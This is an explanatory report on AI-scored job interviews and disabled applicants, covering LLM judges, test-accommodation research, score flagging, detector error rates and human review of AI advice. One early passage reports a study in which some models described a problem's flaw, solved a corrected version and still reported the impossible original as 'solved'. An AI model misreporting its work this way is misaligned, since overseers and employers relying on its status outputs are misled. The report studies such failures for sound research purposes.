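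Model judges sometimes depart from the reference answers they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge even when told to follow the reference. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 correct answers that were missing from the references, and judges given only the references scored them 0.29 to 0.34 on average. Judges also given relevant facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78, which suggests that supplying facts can help judges credit a good answer that the reference omits.

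These facts were about the subject of the question, whereas an employer would need the model to use a fact about the applicant, such as that her pauses come from a stammer. Most current models could probably explain that pauses in stammered speech don't indicate ignorance, but they might still deduct points for the pauses when filling in a rubric.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was sound and the other was physically impossible because one value or assumption had been changed. The models had to end each answer with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

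The best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models together missed 12 out of 90. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model described the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as "solved". A hiring system could fail in the same way if the model's comments mentioned a stammer but the employer's software read only the score.

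When Yang and Wang replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for a reason, three of four models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer of the sound ones. An employer that prompts a model to flag problems with its rubric should therefore check whether it also starts flagging sound scores.

### An experiment on failed assumptions

No study found so far directly tests whether a machine scorer recognises that a design assumption has failed for a particular person. Such a test could be modelled on the paired mechanics problems. Suppose an employer asks spoken questions about its products and takes off points for long pauses, assuming that people pause when they are unsure of the facts. Researchers could record people who stammer and prepare four versions of each answer.

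| Version | What the judge receives | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier present, disclosed | The recording, with a note that the applicant stammers | Withhold the pause score and explain why |
| Barrier present, undisclosed | The same recording without the note | Question the pause score or ask for more information |
| Barrier absent, disclosed | The same words as typed text, scored only for content, with the note | Score normally |
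| Barrier absent, undisclosed | The same typed text without the note | Score normally |

For a judge that accepts only text, people would transcribe the recordings and mark the repetitions and pauses. The typed versions are necessary because a judge might withhold a score whenever anyone mentions a disability. Researchers would calculate the following separately for disclosed and undisclosed cases:

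Recognition = share of scores withheld with the barrier − share withheld without it

Suppose that, after disclosure, one judge withholds 80 percent of scores for recordings and 70 percent for typed answers. Its recognition is the difference, 10 points, and the word "stammer" accounts for most of its withholding. Another judge withholds 60 percent and 5 percent, so its recognition is 55 points. Comparing the content marks for the two typed versions would show whether disclosure also changes the mark, as Kamruzzaman and Kim's results suggest it might.

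The study would also need recordings of fluent speakers who pause because they don't know the answer. A judge that flags their pause scores as doubtful too is responding to pauses in general and has not recognised the stammer. Another version of the note could say only that the applicant's pauses are unrelated to her knowledge. If a judge responded to the word "stammer" but not to this note, it would probably be relying more on the label than on the reason the rubric fails.

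Researchers should record the score, the official status and the written explanation separately. The explanation should meet the standard in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), which requires it to identify the specific flaw and explain it clearly. People who stammer should help rate the explanations, without knowing which model wrote them. Human interviewers should assess the same files and be allowed to abstain as the models are, much as *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) allowed both physicians and models to abstain.

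The undisclosed cases would need the most participants, because judges are likely to recognise few of them. If a judge withheld 12 percent of scores for recordings and 5 percent for typed answers, researchers would need about 250 speakers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ten answers each from 25 people would make a much weaker test, since one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The researchers would then have to repeat the study with other barriers, such as a flat voice or an unreadable chart, because a judge that recognises a stammer may not recognise those.

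If judges turned out to recognise the barrier only after disclosure, an employer could not rely on them to find applicants who had not disclosed. The employer would still have to tell all applicants beforehand that pauses affect the score and ask whether that was a problem.

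## Choosing an accommodation and testing whether it works

If applicants like Ruth reply that pauses are a problem for them, the employer has to decide what to change. Researchers have published hundreds of studies of accommodations, but nearly all concern school and university tests, and most look at extra time or reading the test aloud. An employer that uses interview software can therefore apply the studies' methods more easily than their results.

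### Matching the change to the barrier

The National Center on Educational Outcomes (NCEO) at the University of Minnesota sorts accommodations into changes of presentation, response, setting, and timing or scheduling. *A Summary of Research on the Effects of Test Accommodations* (Thompson, Blount and Thurlow, 2002), one of the centre's first reviews, used these groups. Examples include large print, breaks and a seat near the teacher (NCME, *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities Slides*, 2025). With an automated evaluator, the employer can also change what the software receives or how it calculates the score.

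| Barrier | Possible change | Kind of change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot read small print | Large print or a screen reader | Presentation | Graphs may have no usable description |
| Cannot write or click easily | Dictation, or typing instead of handwriting | Response | Dictation software may add its own errors |
| Works accurately but slowly | Extra time | Timing | Speed may be part of the construct |
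| Is easily distracted | A quiet room | Setting | Little research on whether it helps |
| Speech that software transcribes badly | Typed answers or a corrected transcript | Input to the software | The corrector may improve the answer as well as the transcript |
| A feature that misleads for this person, such as pace | Scoring with that component switched off | Scoring | Scores may no longer be on the same scale |
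| Several scoring problems at once | Trained human raters | Scoring | Raters may penalise the disability themselves |

A diagnosis is a poor guide to which row applies. *Multiple Constructs and Effects of Accommodations on Accommodated Test Scores* (Cawthon, Ho and colleagues, 2009) describes a study in which extra time on a mathematics test gave more help to students who had trouble only with reading than to students who had trouble with mathematics. Both groups had learning disabilities, but extra time can't make up for mathematics a student doesn't know.

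The amount of extra time also needs a reason. Exam boards in England usually grant 25 percent, while 50 percent is more common in the United States. *Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025), a review for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, found no apparent empirical basis for choosing 25 percent over any other amount. The employer can work out a figure for Ruth from her speaking pace. She needs three and a half minutes, or 75 percent more time, to say as many words as a typical applicant says in two minutes.

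Switching off a component takes care, because the method can change whether someone passes. Ruth's invented score gave content a weight of 0.5, pace 0.3 and gaze 0.2, and came to 55 with her pace treated as average. If the software instead drops pace and scales up the other two weights to add up to one, she scores 57, which is enough to pass if the cut-off is 56. The method also affects how widely scores spread. If the features are uncorrelated and normally distributed, about 17 percent of past candidates score above 56 with pace included, 13 percent with everyone's pace set to average, and 22 percent with the larger weights.

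The employer can avoid this problem by rescoring all past candidates without pace and ranking Ruth among them. She is in the top 18 percent with either formula. Better still, the employer could leave pace out of everyone's score unless the job requires it.

The human raters in Loukina and Buzick's study tended to score more harshly than the machine did, so moving a candidate with a speech impairment to human raters could lower her score, rightly or wrongly.

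Teachers have not been very good at deciding which students should get which accommodation. *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, by Sireci, Li and Scarpati, describes a study of about 1,200 students in which teachers could not predict who would benefit from having a test read aloud. In another study it reviews, teachers recommended accommodations for too many students with learning disabilities. The researchers, led by Lynn Fuchs, gave each student short tests with and without the accommodation. A student received it only if her gain exceeded the average gain of students without disabilities by more than one standard deviation, with a statistical correction.

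If students without disabilities gain an average of 2 points from extra time, with a standard deviation of 3, a student with a disability would have to gain more than 5 points, ignoring the correction. This is better evidence than a teacher's guess, but if gains follow the normal curve, 16 percent of students who get only the ordinary benefit would also gain that much. A student who needs extra time could miss the threshold because of bad luck on one short test. An employer could let an applicant try a practice question with and without a change, as long as it used the result to help choose a change, not to refuse one.

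### Comparing who gains

In 1994 the measurement specialist and lawyer S. E. Phillips proposed asking, "Would nondisabled examinees benefit if allowed the same accommodation?" (quoted by Rodriguez and Thurlow). If so, she thought, the accommodation might be hard to defend. Researchers turned this into the interaction hypothesis, under which a valid accommodation raises only the scores of people who need it. A weaker version, often called differential boost, requires only that disabled people gain more than others do. Usage varies, and Rodriguez and Thurlow swap the two names.

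To test either version, researchers give both groups a test with and without the accommodation and compare four averages:

Interaction = disabled students' gain − other students' gain

Here are three invented results for extra time on a history test.

| Result | Group | Standard time | Extra time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only disabled students gain | Disabled | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| | Others | 60 | 60 | 0 |
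| Disabled students gain more | Disabled | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| | Others | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Equal gains | Disabled | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| | Others | 60 | 72 | 12 |

The interaction is 12 in the first case, 8 in the second and 0 in the third. Equal gains mean the time limit lowers everyone's score by 12 marks. If speed is not part of what the test is meant to measure, the limit is too short for the whole class and the examiner should change it.

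Differential boost is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose extra time removes all time pressure, raising disabled students' scores by 12 marks and other students' scores by 4. Suppose also that when everyone has extra time, disabled students score 12 marks lower than the others, and that this is the true gap. When everyone has standard time, the gap is 20 marks, which is 8 too many. When only disabled students have extra time, it is 8 marks, which is 4 too few. The accommodation halves the error but does not remove it, because the other students are still short of time.

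If both groups would gain equally from extra time, the true gap is 20 marks. Scores under standard time show this gap, but giving extra time only to disabled students shrinks the measured gap to 8. In general, giving extra time to one group makes the comparison between groups more accurate only if that group gains more than twice as much as the others would. Giving everyone enough time removes the error in all three cases. This rule is about group averages, so it can't be used to decide whether a particular student needs more time, and the law does not make her accommodation depend on it.

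An accommodation can also be wrong even if it helps the intended group more than others. If an arithmetic test allowed calculators, students with severe difficulties in arithmetic would probably gain far more than anyone else, but the test would no longer measure arithmetic.

A study's design can also create an interaction. In 1991 M. Kay Runyan recorded the reading scores of 16 university students with learning disabilities and 15 without, first after 20 minutes and again when they finished. Only the students with disabilities gained significantly. But students who finished within 20 minutes could not gain, even if extra time might have helped them on a longer or harder test.

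Most studies also have few participants for the question they are meant to answer. If students' gains have a standard deviation of 7 marks, researchers need about 85 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-mark difference between the average gains.

### Evidence on extra time

The National Academies commissioned a review by Sireci and his co-authors and drew on it in *Keeping Score for All* (2004). The reviewers found more than 150 papers on accommodations, about 40 of which tested the effects on scores. Usually all students gained and those with disabilities gained more, so they concluded that the strict hypothesis was "on shaky ground" and proposed the weaker one. They published a shorter version of the review in 2005, which later researchers often cite.

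The difference between groups can be very small. A 1999 meta-analysis by Chiu and Pearson found that extra time raised scores by an average of 0.37 standard deviations for students with disabilities and 0.30 for others. That barely passes the differential-boost test, and the gain for students with disabilities is far less than twice the gain for others. Chiu and Pearson warned that results varied so much between studies that the averages could be misleading.

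On the SAT, an American university admission test, the answer can depend on the subject. Wayne Camara and colleagues studied students who took the test twice in the mid-1990s. Those with learning disabilities who had extra time only the second time gained 38.1 points in mathematics and 44.6 in the verbal section. Students without disabilities gained 11.8 and 12.9 from taking the test again. Students who had extra time first and standard time second lost 6.1 and 8.6 points. A separate study estimated what students without disabilities would gain from 50 percent more time.

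| Rough estimate of the effect of extra time | Mathematics | Verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Learning disability, from those who gained extra time | 26 points | 32 points |
| Learning disability, from those who lost it | 18 points | 22 points |
| No disability | About 20 points | About 10 points |

The estimates for students with learning disabilities allow for the ordinary gain from a second attempt. In the verbal section, these students gained two to three times as much as other students. In mathematics, the gains were about equal, which suggests that the time limit held nearly everyone back. But these students were not randomly assigned to conditions, and some may have asked for extra time because their first attempt went unusually badly.

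Cuff and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of extra time, 32 of them American. Disabled students usually gained more than other students, but in some studies everyone gained about equally, and in a few nobody gained. Much of this variation seems to come from how tight the time limits were. In two studies where no group gained, most students had already finished within the standard time. In some studies where students without disabilities gained more, the researchers had deliberately made the test too long for anyone to finish, even with extra time. In one study, students with more symptoms of ADHD gained less, perhaps because those symptoms made it hard to use the extra time.

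Cawthon and colleagues found that extra time seemed to help students more on tasks with a lot of language, such as word problems, than on plain calculation.

Reviews that count successes and failures are an unreliable basis for policy. NCEO's *Accommodations Toolkit* covers 26 studies of extra time, 11 of which found a positive effect. In *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of Test Accommodations* (2012), Rogers, Christian and Thurlow found that students with disabilities benefited in half the relevant studies from 2009 and 2010. These counts depend on how a reviewer reads each study. For example, Cuff and colleagues list a study of sixth-grade reading as showing similar gains for students with and without learning disabilities. But Sireci and colleagues report that students with learning disabilities in the same study gained 0.61 grade levels, while other students gained 0.38 in one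 school district and 0.09 in another.

Recent studies can measure more because computers record what students do during a test. In 2017, eighth graders took the mathematics test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test of American students, on tablets. Michigan State University (2023) reports that nearly 60 percent of the students with disabilities were eligible for extra time, but only 28.7 percent of those eligible used it. *Research Question 1*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, reports that students who thought the test unimportant were less likely to use extra time, and those who used text-to-speech were more likely to. Teachers College also reports, from its work on fourth and eighth graders, that most of those who used extra time earned no additional points during it.

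NAEP has no consequences for students, so they would probably use more of their time on an exam that decides a university place. Average effects can also hide large benefits for a few students. *Extended Time Accommodation and the Academic, Behavioral, and Psychological Outcomes* (Wei and Zhang, 2024) studied students with learning disabilities who took the 2017 NAEP test. Those with the accommodation did best when they used about 50 percent more time. Digital Promise's *Making Extended Time Work for All Students* (2025) describes three patterns among students with learning disabilities: some rush, some spend too long at the start and fade, and some work methodically but run out of time. Extended time helps the third group most.

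Adding more accommodations does not necessarily help. Digital Promise's *Rethinking Testing Accommodations to Effectively Support Learners* (2025) summarises a study in which students who received only extra time had higher mathematics scores than those who received breaks or both. However, schools had chosen which accommodations each student received, and they may have given breaks to the students who found tests hardest.

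There are few new experiments on accommodations. NCEO found 13 studies from 2024, most of them about opinions or practice. Six compared scores, and only three of those included students without disabilities.

### Evidence on reading aloud and language help

Sireci and colleagues describe several experiments on reading a test aloud. The gains in the table are in standard deviations.

| Year | Test | Students with disabilities | Other students |
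|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.76 | −0.20 |
| 2000 | Reading comprehension, grades 3 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 2000 | Four subjects including reading, grades 6 to 8 | About 0.75 | About 0.50 |
| 2002 | Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The grade 3 to 5 study had only 31 students. The review's discussion of the study treats the result as support for the interaction hypothesis, but its summary lists the result as "no gain", apparently because the p-value was 0.06. Counting only significant results would miss a large estimated effect.

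The mathematics results are easier to defend than the reading ones, because a student who hears a word problem still has to solve it. A student who hears a reading passage does not have to decode print, so a larger gain for poor readers may show only that the test no longer measures what they find hard. A research review for the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, concluded that reading aloud probably changes what a reading test measures, and advised against combining read-aloud scores with ordinary ones.

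In their 2014 meta-analysis, Heather Buzick and Elizabeth Stone found that reading a test aloud raised reading scores for students with and without disabilities, with larger gains for those with disabilities. The average effects in mathematics were small. The accommodation therefore raised scores most in reading, where it was also most likely to change the skill being tested.

A narrower change can avoid much of this problem. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned third-graders to take the Texas reading test either normally or over two sessions, with someone reading aloud only the proper nouns and question stems. Students still had to read the passages themselves. Only those with decoding difficulties benefited, and their odds of passing rose sevenfold. This is one of the clearest results for the strict hypothesis, probably because the researchers chose both the students and the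 help to match one barrier.

A dictionary limited to the words on the test has shown a similar pattern for people working in a second language. In a study of 422 eighth-graders taking a science test, the dictionary raised English learners' scores by about 0.38 standard deviations and did not significantly affect other students' scores. Simplifying the English of the questions produced smaller and less consistent gains.

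Whether a person or a computer reads the test aloud seems to matter less. In a study of 81 secondary students with learning disabilities, a teacher and a computer raised mathematics scores by similar amounts. About two-thirds preferred the computer because it was anonymous, which is a good reason to offer text-to-speech to everyone without making anyone ask. But text-to-speech can distract some people. *NAEP accommodations* found mixed associations between its use and test performance.

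### The dispute over extra time

In *Module 31*, Lovett accepts that some students need accommodations but objects to granting them too readily. If extra time would also help students without disabilities, a diagnosis can raise a student's score even when the student has no disability, and families who can pay thousands of dollars for a private evaluation can get one more easily. The income gap in formal accommodation plans is consistent with this, but it does not show how many of the richer students lacked a real need. In the college admissions fraud that American prosecutors exposed in 2019, some parents obtained extra time for their children as part of a scheme to cheat on the SAT and ACT.

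Defenders reply that whether extra time works and who can get it are separate questions. Digital Promise argues from the NAEP data that extra time makes tests fairer for students with learning disabilities "without inflating their abilities". If poor students cannot afford a diagnosis, schools can pay for evaluations or accept other evidence. Taking extra time away from richer students with dyslexia would not help poorer ones. In 2000, California's state auditor concluded that some students may have received undeserved extra time on standardised tests while others may have missed help they needed.

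Digital Promise's claim goes somewhat beyond its evidence. In the NAEP studies, students who used extra time scored higher than similar students who did not, but those who chose to keep working may have been more motivated. A study of only students with disabilities also cannot show what other students would have gained from extra time.

The SAT estimates suggest that each side can be right about some tests. Extra time for students with learning disabilities probably made verbal scores more comparable and mathematics scores less so. Sireci and colleagues conclude instead from gains like these that many tests should have looser time limits for everyone. Massachusetts had already removed time limits from its state tests. Cuff and colleagues likewise argue that too much extra time gives no real advantage if other students can already do their best in the standard time.

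The SAT now allows more time per question. Its last paper version allowed 180 minutes for 154 questions, or about 70 seconds each, while the digital version allows 134 minutes for 98, or about 82 seconds each.

Some students would still need individual extra time if the limit were relaxed for everyone. Suppose most students need 60 minutes for an exam that allows 50, and a student who uses a screen reader needs 120. Raising the limit to 75 minutes removes the time pressure on almost everyone else but leaves her 45 minutes short. Longer exams also require more money and staff time from schools. An employer that uses recorded interviews has less reason to keep a short limit, because letting all applicants talk for up to four minutes costs almost nothing if software scores the answers. The employer would then have to check that the software does not give answers higher scores just for being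 longer.

### Predicting later performance

If accommodated scores mean the same as ordinary ones, they should predict later results about equally well. Sireci and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Cara Cahalan and colleagues that compared SAT scores with first-year university grades. Scores earned with extra time by students with learning disabilities predicted grades less closely than ordinary scores did. For men, the SAT predicted grades 0.21 standard deviations higher than they turned out to be, but for women the difference was 0.02. Adding school grades to the prediction greatly reduced the overall error. Many of the students did better than their scores predicted.

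This could reasonably mean that some students got too much extra time, or that their universities did not give them the support they needed, in which case even an accurate SAT score would predict grades that are too high. The researchers also could not match students by the courses they took. Cahalan's study therefore weakens the claim that the scores are interchangeable, but it does not show that extra time caused the difference.

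Employers face the same difficulty. If Ruth gets three and a half minutes in her interview and then works under a manager who cuts her off, her performance ratings may fall below what her interview predicted. Before blaming the accommodation, the employer should check whether her job had the barrier that the accommodation removed from the interview.

### The history of flagging

For years, testing companies marked, or "flagged," scores earned with extra time because they could not show that these scores meant the same thing as scores earned in the standard time. Admissions officers could then treat flagged scores with caution, but they could also infer that the applicant probably had a disability.

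Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, took the GMAT, a business school admission test, on a computer with extra time. Educational Testing Service (ETS) flagged his score, and he sued in 1999. In *Breimhorst v. ETS*, a federal judge in California refused in 2000 to dismiss the main disability claims. He reasoned that ETS had to make its tests measure disabled people's abilities as accurately as everyone else's, and could not just flag a score to warn that the test might not have done so. ETS settled in 2001 and agreed to stop flagging extra time on the GMAT, the GRE and several other tests.

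The College Board, which owns the SAT, then agreed to ask a panel of experts about its own flags. The panel voted four to two in 2002 to end them, with Sireci in the majority, and the College Board did so the following year. The makers of the ACT also stopped flagging. The Law School Admission Council continued until 2014, when it agreed to stop in a settlement with the Justice Department and California.

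Courts had not all agreed. In *Doe v. National Board of Medical Examiners* (1999), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the board flag the score of a medical student with multiple sclerosis, partly because he had not shown that scores earned with extra time were comparable to other scores. The disagreement is about who should bear the consequences when nobody has good evidence on comparability. Under the Justice Department's later guidance on testing accommodations, testing companies largely do. Under that guidance, they should report accommodated scores in the same way as others, and flags that keep disabled people from competing fairly violate the ADA.

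Interview software can accidentally flag applicants who had an accommodation. If a manager's screen shows "pace scoring disabled" beside an applicant's name, the manager may guess why. Auditors need to know which applicants had an accommodation, so the employer should keep that record where the people making the hiring decision can't see it.

### Comparability when software does the scoring

For school tests, researchers have a fair amount of evidence on whether accommodated scores are comparable with ordinary ones. Rogers and colleagues counted 21 findings on whether accommodations changed what a test measured, and only two showed a difference. Kavanaugh's results for a science test broadly agree, but the computer program in her study only presented the questions and did not judge speech, writing or behaviour.

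There is almost no direct evidence on AI scoring. Some candidates in Loukina and Buzick's study had accommodations, but the researchers compared machine scores with human scores, so they could not tell whether the accommodations had made these candidates' scores comparable with those of other candidates.

*Do face masks introduce bias in speech technologies?* (2020) compared people who took an English speaking test in masks during the pandemic with a matched group who had taken it earlier without them. The masks changed the sound of the recordings, but the study found no difference in human or automated scores. A vendor could test an accommodation in a similar way, by comparing candidates who use it with matched candidates who don't. The mask result is weak evidence about disability, since a mask muffles speech without making it less fluent.

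No published study appears to compare accommodated and standard scores from AI interviews, so a vendor that calls its accommodated scores comparable should be able to produce its own data.

Employers could test accommodations more easily than schools can. A school testing extra time needs students to sit two tests, and they may do better on the second because of practice. An employer can test a corrected transcript by scoring the same recording twice, with and without the corrections. Here are invented results on a ten-point scale for content.

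| Group | Automatic transcript | Corrected transcript | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who stammer | 4.2 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluent speakers | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.1 |

People who stammer gain 11 times as much as fluent speakers, so correcting transcripts only for those who stammer would make the comparison between the groups much more accurate. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.8, about ten people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference this large.

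To find out whether 5.3 is the right score, the employer also needs raters who understand stammered speech to mark the same answers. If the differences between their marks and the machine's have a standard deviation of 0.8, a vendor could estimate the average difference to within 0.2 points by recruiting and paying about 60 people who stammer.

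## Deciding what happens when a score cannot be trusted

An employer can offer every accommodation that the evidence supports and still have reason to doubt some scores. Ruth may not have asked to type her answers because nobody told her that pace counted, or the software may have transcribed one of her blocks as words she never said. The employer has to decide whether to use her score, and what happens to her application if it doesn't. It should settle this before anyone applies, because a manager who has to fill a vacancy by Friday will be tempted to use whatever score the software gives.

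### The decision, step by step

| Step | What the employer does | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the doubt | Accepts a doubt from the applicant, the software or a reviewer, without asking for a diagnosis | She reports that the recording stopped during a pause |
| Hold the score | Withholds the doubtful score and any rejection that depends on it | The manager sees "result pending" |
| Offer an alternative route | Lets the applicant choose another way to show the same skill | She can type her answers or have a person score the recording |
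| Decide | Gives the decision to a trained reviewer outside the hiring team | The reviewer marks what she says about calming customers |
| Compare | Puts the new result on the same scale as everyone else's | Her typed answers get an equivalent interview score |
| Close | Tells the applicant the outcome and stores the reason separately | The manager sees an ordinary score |

All applicants, disabled or not, should be able to raise a doubt about the test before, during or after it. *Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026), a survey report from the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), quotes a nondisabled candidate who could not read the text on the screen, accidentally submitted an empty answer and did not reach the next stage. Software could easily have detected the empty recording and let the candidate try again.

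When an alternative is easy to provide, such as typed answers, applicants who say they need it should get it without proof. A flag from the software should lead only to an offer of an alternative or a review. A reviewer can also question a score that conflicts with other evidence, as when customers praised D.K.'s calls but the software marked them down.

Luria and colleagues recommend giving applicants enough time to request an accommodation before the assessment, and giving someone the authority to act on requests promptly. Someone also has to tell applicants they can ask. In NBC DFW's *Disabled workers are getting screened out of digital hiring*, a psychologist at HighMatch, which sells assessments, says vendors typically aren't allowed to contact candidates about accommodations, so the employer has to do it. Luria thinks the vendor and the employer are both responsible. Their contract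 should name the person who answers requests, because otherwise each company may leave them to the other.

Holding a score protects Ruth only if the job is still open when her result arrives. The employer should set a deadline for the review, and if it can't meet it, it can move her to the next stage, as Mr Meier asked BT to do. Managers should see "result pending" for every late score, whatever the reason, so that the label doesn't single her out.

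A typed answer may be easier or harder to score well on than a spoken one, so the employer also needs a way to compare them. Suppose 200 volunteers answer similar questions in both formats, half of them typing first. Their spoken answers average 5.6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and their typed answers average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 1.2. Psychometricians can convert one scale to the other with linear linking:

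Equivalent spoken score = spoken average + (typed score − typed average) × spoken SD ÷ typed SD

If Ruth scores 7.2 for her typed answers, the equivalent spoken score is 5.6 + (7.2 − 6.0) × 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 7.1. The volunteers must be comfortable using both formats. If many of them stammered, their low spoken scores would lower the converted scores too, and applicants like Ruth would still be at a disadvantage. With only 50 volunteers, the spoken average would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, which could move someone across a cut-off. A small employer would do better to have a person judge both kinds of answer against the same written criteria and decide only whether each applicant meets the standard.

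### The arithmetic of automatic flags

Suppose the interview software misjudges 300 of 10,000 applicants, and a detector catches 60 percent of those 300 but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,700.

Right flags = 300 × 0.60 = 180

Wrong flags = 9,700 × 0.05 = 485

Share of flags that are right = 180 ÷ (180 + 485) = 27 percent

The detector misses the remaining 120 people. The employer can change the detector's threshold to catch more of the 300, but this would also flag more of the others. The rates in the table are invented, and the last column assumes that a review takes 15 minutes.

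| Threshold | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right | Missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 1% | 90 | 97 | 48% | 210 | 47 |
| Middle | 60% | 5% | 180 | 485 | 27% | 120 | 166 |
| Loose | 80% | 15% | 240 | 1,455 | 14% | 60 | 424 |
| Very loose | 90% | 30% | 270 | 2,910 | 8% | 30 | 795 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one takes about five extra reviews for each additional person found. The next step takes 17 extra reviews per additional person, and the last takes about 50. Two reviewers with a free week have about 75 hours in total, so they could handle only the strict threshold and would never see 210 of the 300 people.

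Reviewers are still far better off with the middle threshold than with no detector, because 27 percent of the applicants it flags have wrong scores, compared with only 3 percent of applicants picked at random. But 27 percent is much too low to justify rejecting anyone. An employer that rejected all 665 flagged applicants would turn away 485 people whose scores were correct and 180 who had already been scored unfairly. Even a detector that was always right would not justify rejection, because a flag means only that the employer doesn't yet know how good the applicant is.

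A catch rate of 60 percent is also optimistic. If 100 of the 300 face a barrier like Grace's small print, which makes them look exactly like weaker candidates, the detector will flag about 5 of those 100, the same rate as for people outside the 300. It would then find about 125 of the 300.

### Whether human reviewers correct the error

Many employers already have people check what the software recommends. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey which found that only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. The paper's own experiment gives reason to doubt that such checks achieve much.

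Researchers asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview for each of several jobs, with four minutes per job. The résumés signalled each man's race through his name and memberships, and the main candidates were about equally qualified. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured no group, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90 percent of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias.

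The experiment may overstate how easily reviewers give in. The candidates were equally good, so nobody had to pick a worse one to agree with the AI. Participants also didn't have to work with the person they chose.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested people closer to the real job. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants, and based their pay partly on how one of the applicants they chose performed. Some participants got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. Participants were equally likely to follow the advice of either AI.

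The fair AI reduced gender bias in participants' choices but not bias by nationality, so some participants evidently overrode good advice to suit their own preferences. In interviews afterwards, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Luria and colleagues suggest written policies that state a tool's purpose, its limits and how much weight to give its output.

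*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a real recruitment platform, where recruiters who searched a CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. More deliberation by recruiters also led to fairer outcomes. These recruiters searched on their own, which is a different task from approving or rejecting a machine's suggestion. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment also chose evenly when they had no advice. An employer should therefore have the reviewer score Ruth's answers before seeing the machine's score, and allow more than four minutes.

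None of these experiments tested errors caused by a disability. Such errors could be easier to correct, because a reviewer who listens to the recording can hear that the transcript is wrong. They could also be harder to correct, because many employers are themselves biased against disabled applicants. The reviewer needs to know which part of the score is in doubt, but usually doesn't need the diagnosis.

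Detection and review each miss some errors, and these add up. If the detector finds 180 of the 300 misjudged applicants and reviewers correct half of those, 210 people still end up with the wrong score. An employer that describes its system as having "human oversight" should be able to say how many people its own process leaves with the wrong score.

### Guessing at a disability or waiting for disclosure

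Suppose the 300 applicants were all misjudged because of a disability. If an applicant were flagged, the chance that she has a disability affecting her score would rise from 3 percent to 27 percent. The employer would have learned something about her health that it is not allowed to ask about before a job offer, and it would be wrong about most of the people it suspected.

A flag's wording and recipient affect how much it reveals about an applicant. Labeling Ruth's recording "possible stammer" comes close to diagnosing her, while "transcript unreliable" could also describe an applicant with a bad microphone or a strong accent. Better still, the software can first notify Ruth that it couldn't score her recording reliably and let her choose between typing and a human listener, so the hiring manager never needs to see the flag.

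An employer that doesn't look for problems has to rely on applicants to report them. Signal49's *Supporting Employees with Disabilities* reports on a survey of 1,000 working-age disabled adults, conducted with a Canadian employment association in winter 2024–25. While 70.7 percent of those with jobs had told their current employer about their disability, only 57.0 percent had told a prospective employer when applying. The rate for any single application is probably lower, since someone who disclosed once may not have done so at other times. More than two-thirds worried that disclosure could hurt their chances of being hired.

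Their worries have some basis in experience. People who had requested workplace accommodations reported difficulties including outright refusal (20.0 percent), a process that took too long (26.9 percent) and retaliation (16.3 percent).

Other surveys found different disclosure rates because they covered different groups. In AFB's *Application, Assessment, and Interviewing*, 81 percent of blind and low-vision participants had told their current or most recent employer about their disability. Blindness is often hard to hide, and the figure leaves out people who never got a job. The rate was 85 percent among white participants and 75 percent among others, so an employer that waits for disclosure may miss a larger share of disabled people from minority groups. NBC DFW cites a survey in which 56 percent of disabled workers did not disclose their need for accommodations, but that figure comes from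 Inclusively, a company that sells workplace support.

Some workers disclose a condition but hide how much difficulty it causes, according to *Nearly half of workers with disabilities hide impact of health condition* (2026), from the Canadian research institute IWH.

Using both disclosure and detection finds more people than using either alone. If 57 percent of the 300 disclose and the detector catches 60 percent of the rest, about 52 people remain unidentified. The real number would probably be higher, because someone who is good at hiding a difficulty may also be hard for software to detect.

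The test can also expose a disability that an applicant wanted to keep private. Most of Luria and colleagues' participants thought it would be very hard to finish the assessments without revealing their disability, either through their performance or by asking for help. At least one spent most of their effort on hiding it rather than on the task. A few thought early disclosure was useful because they would not want to work for an employer who objected.

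### Ways to help people who do not disclose

The most direct remedy is to let every applicant choose a format without giving a reason. Signal49 recommends offering several formats, questions in advance, breaks and quiet spaces to every applicant on the same terms, and describing them in the job advertisement. One of Luria and colleagues' participants imagined a menu at the start of the test with large type, audio and extra time, each listed beside a disability. The menu would reveal less about the applicant if it listed only the options.

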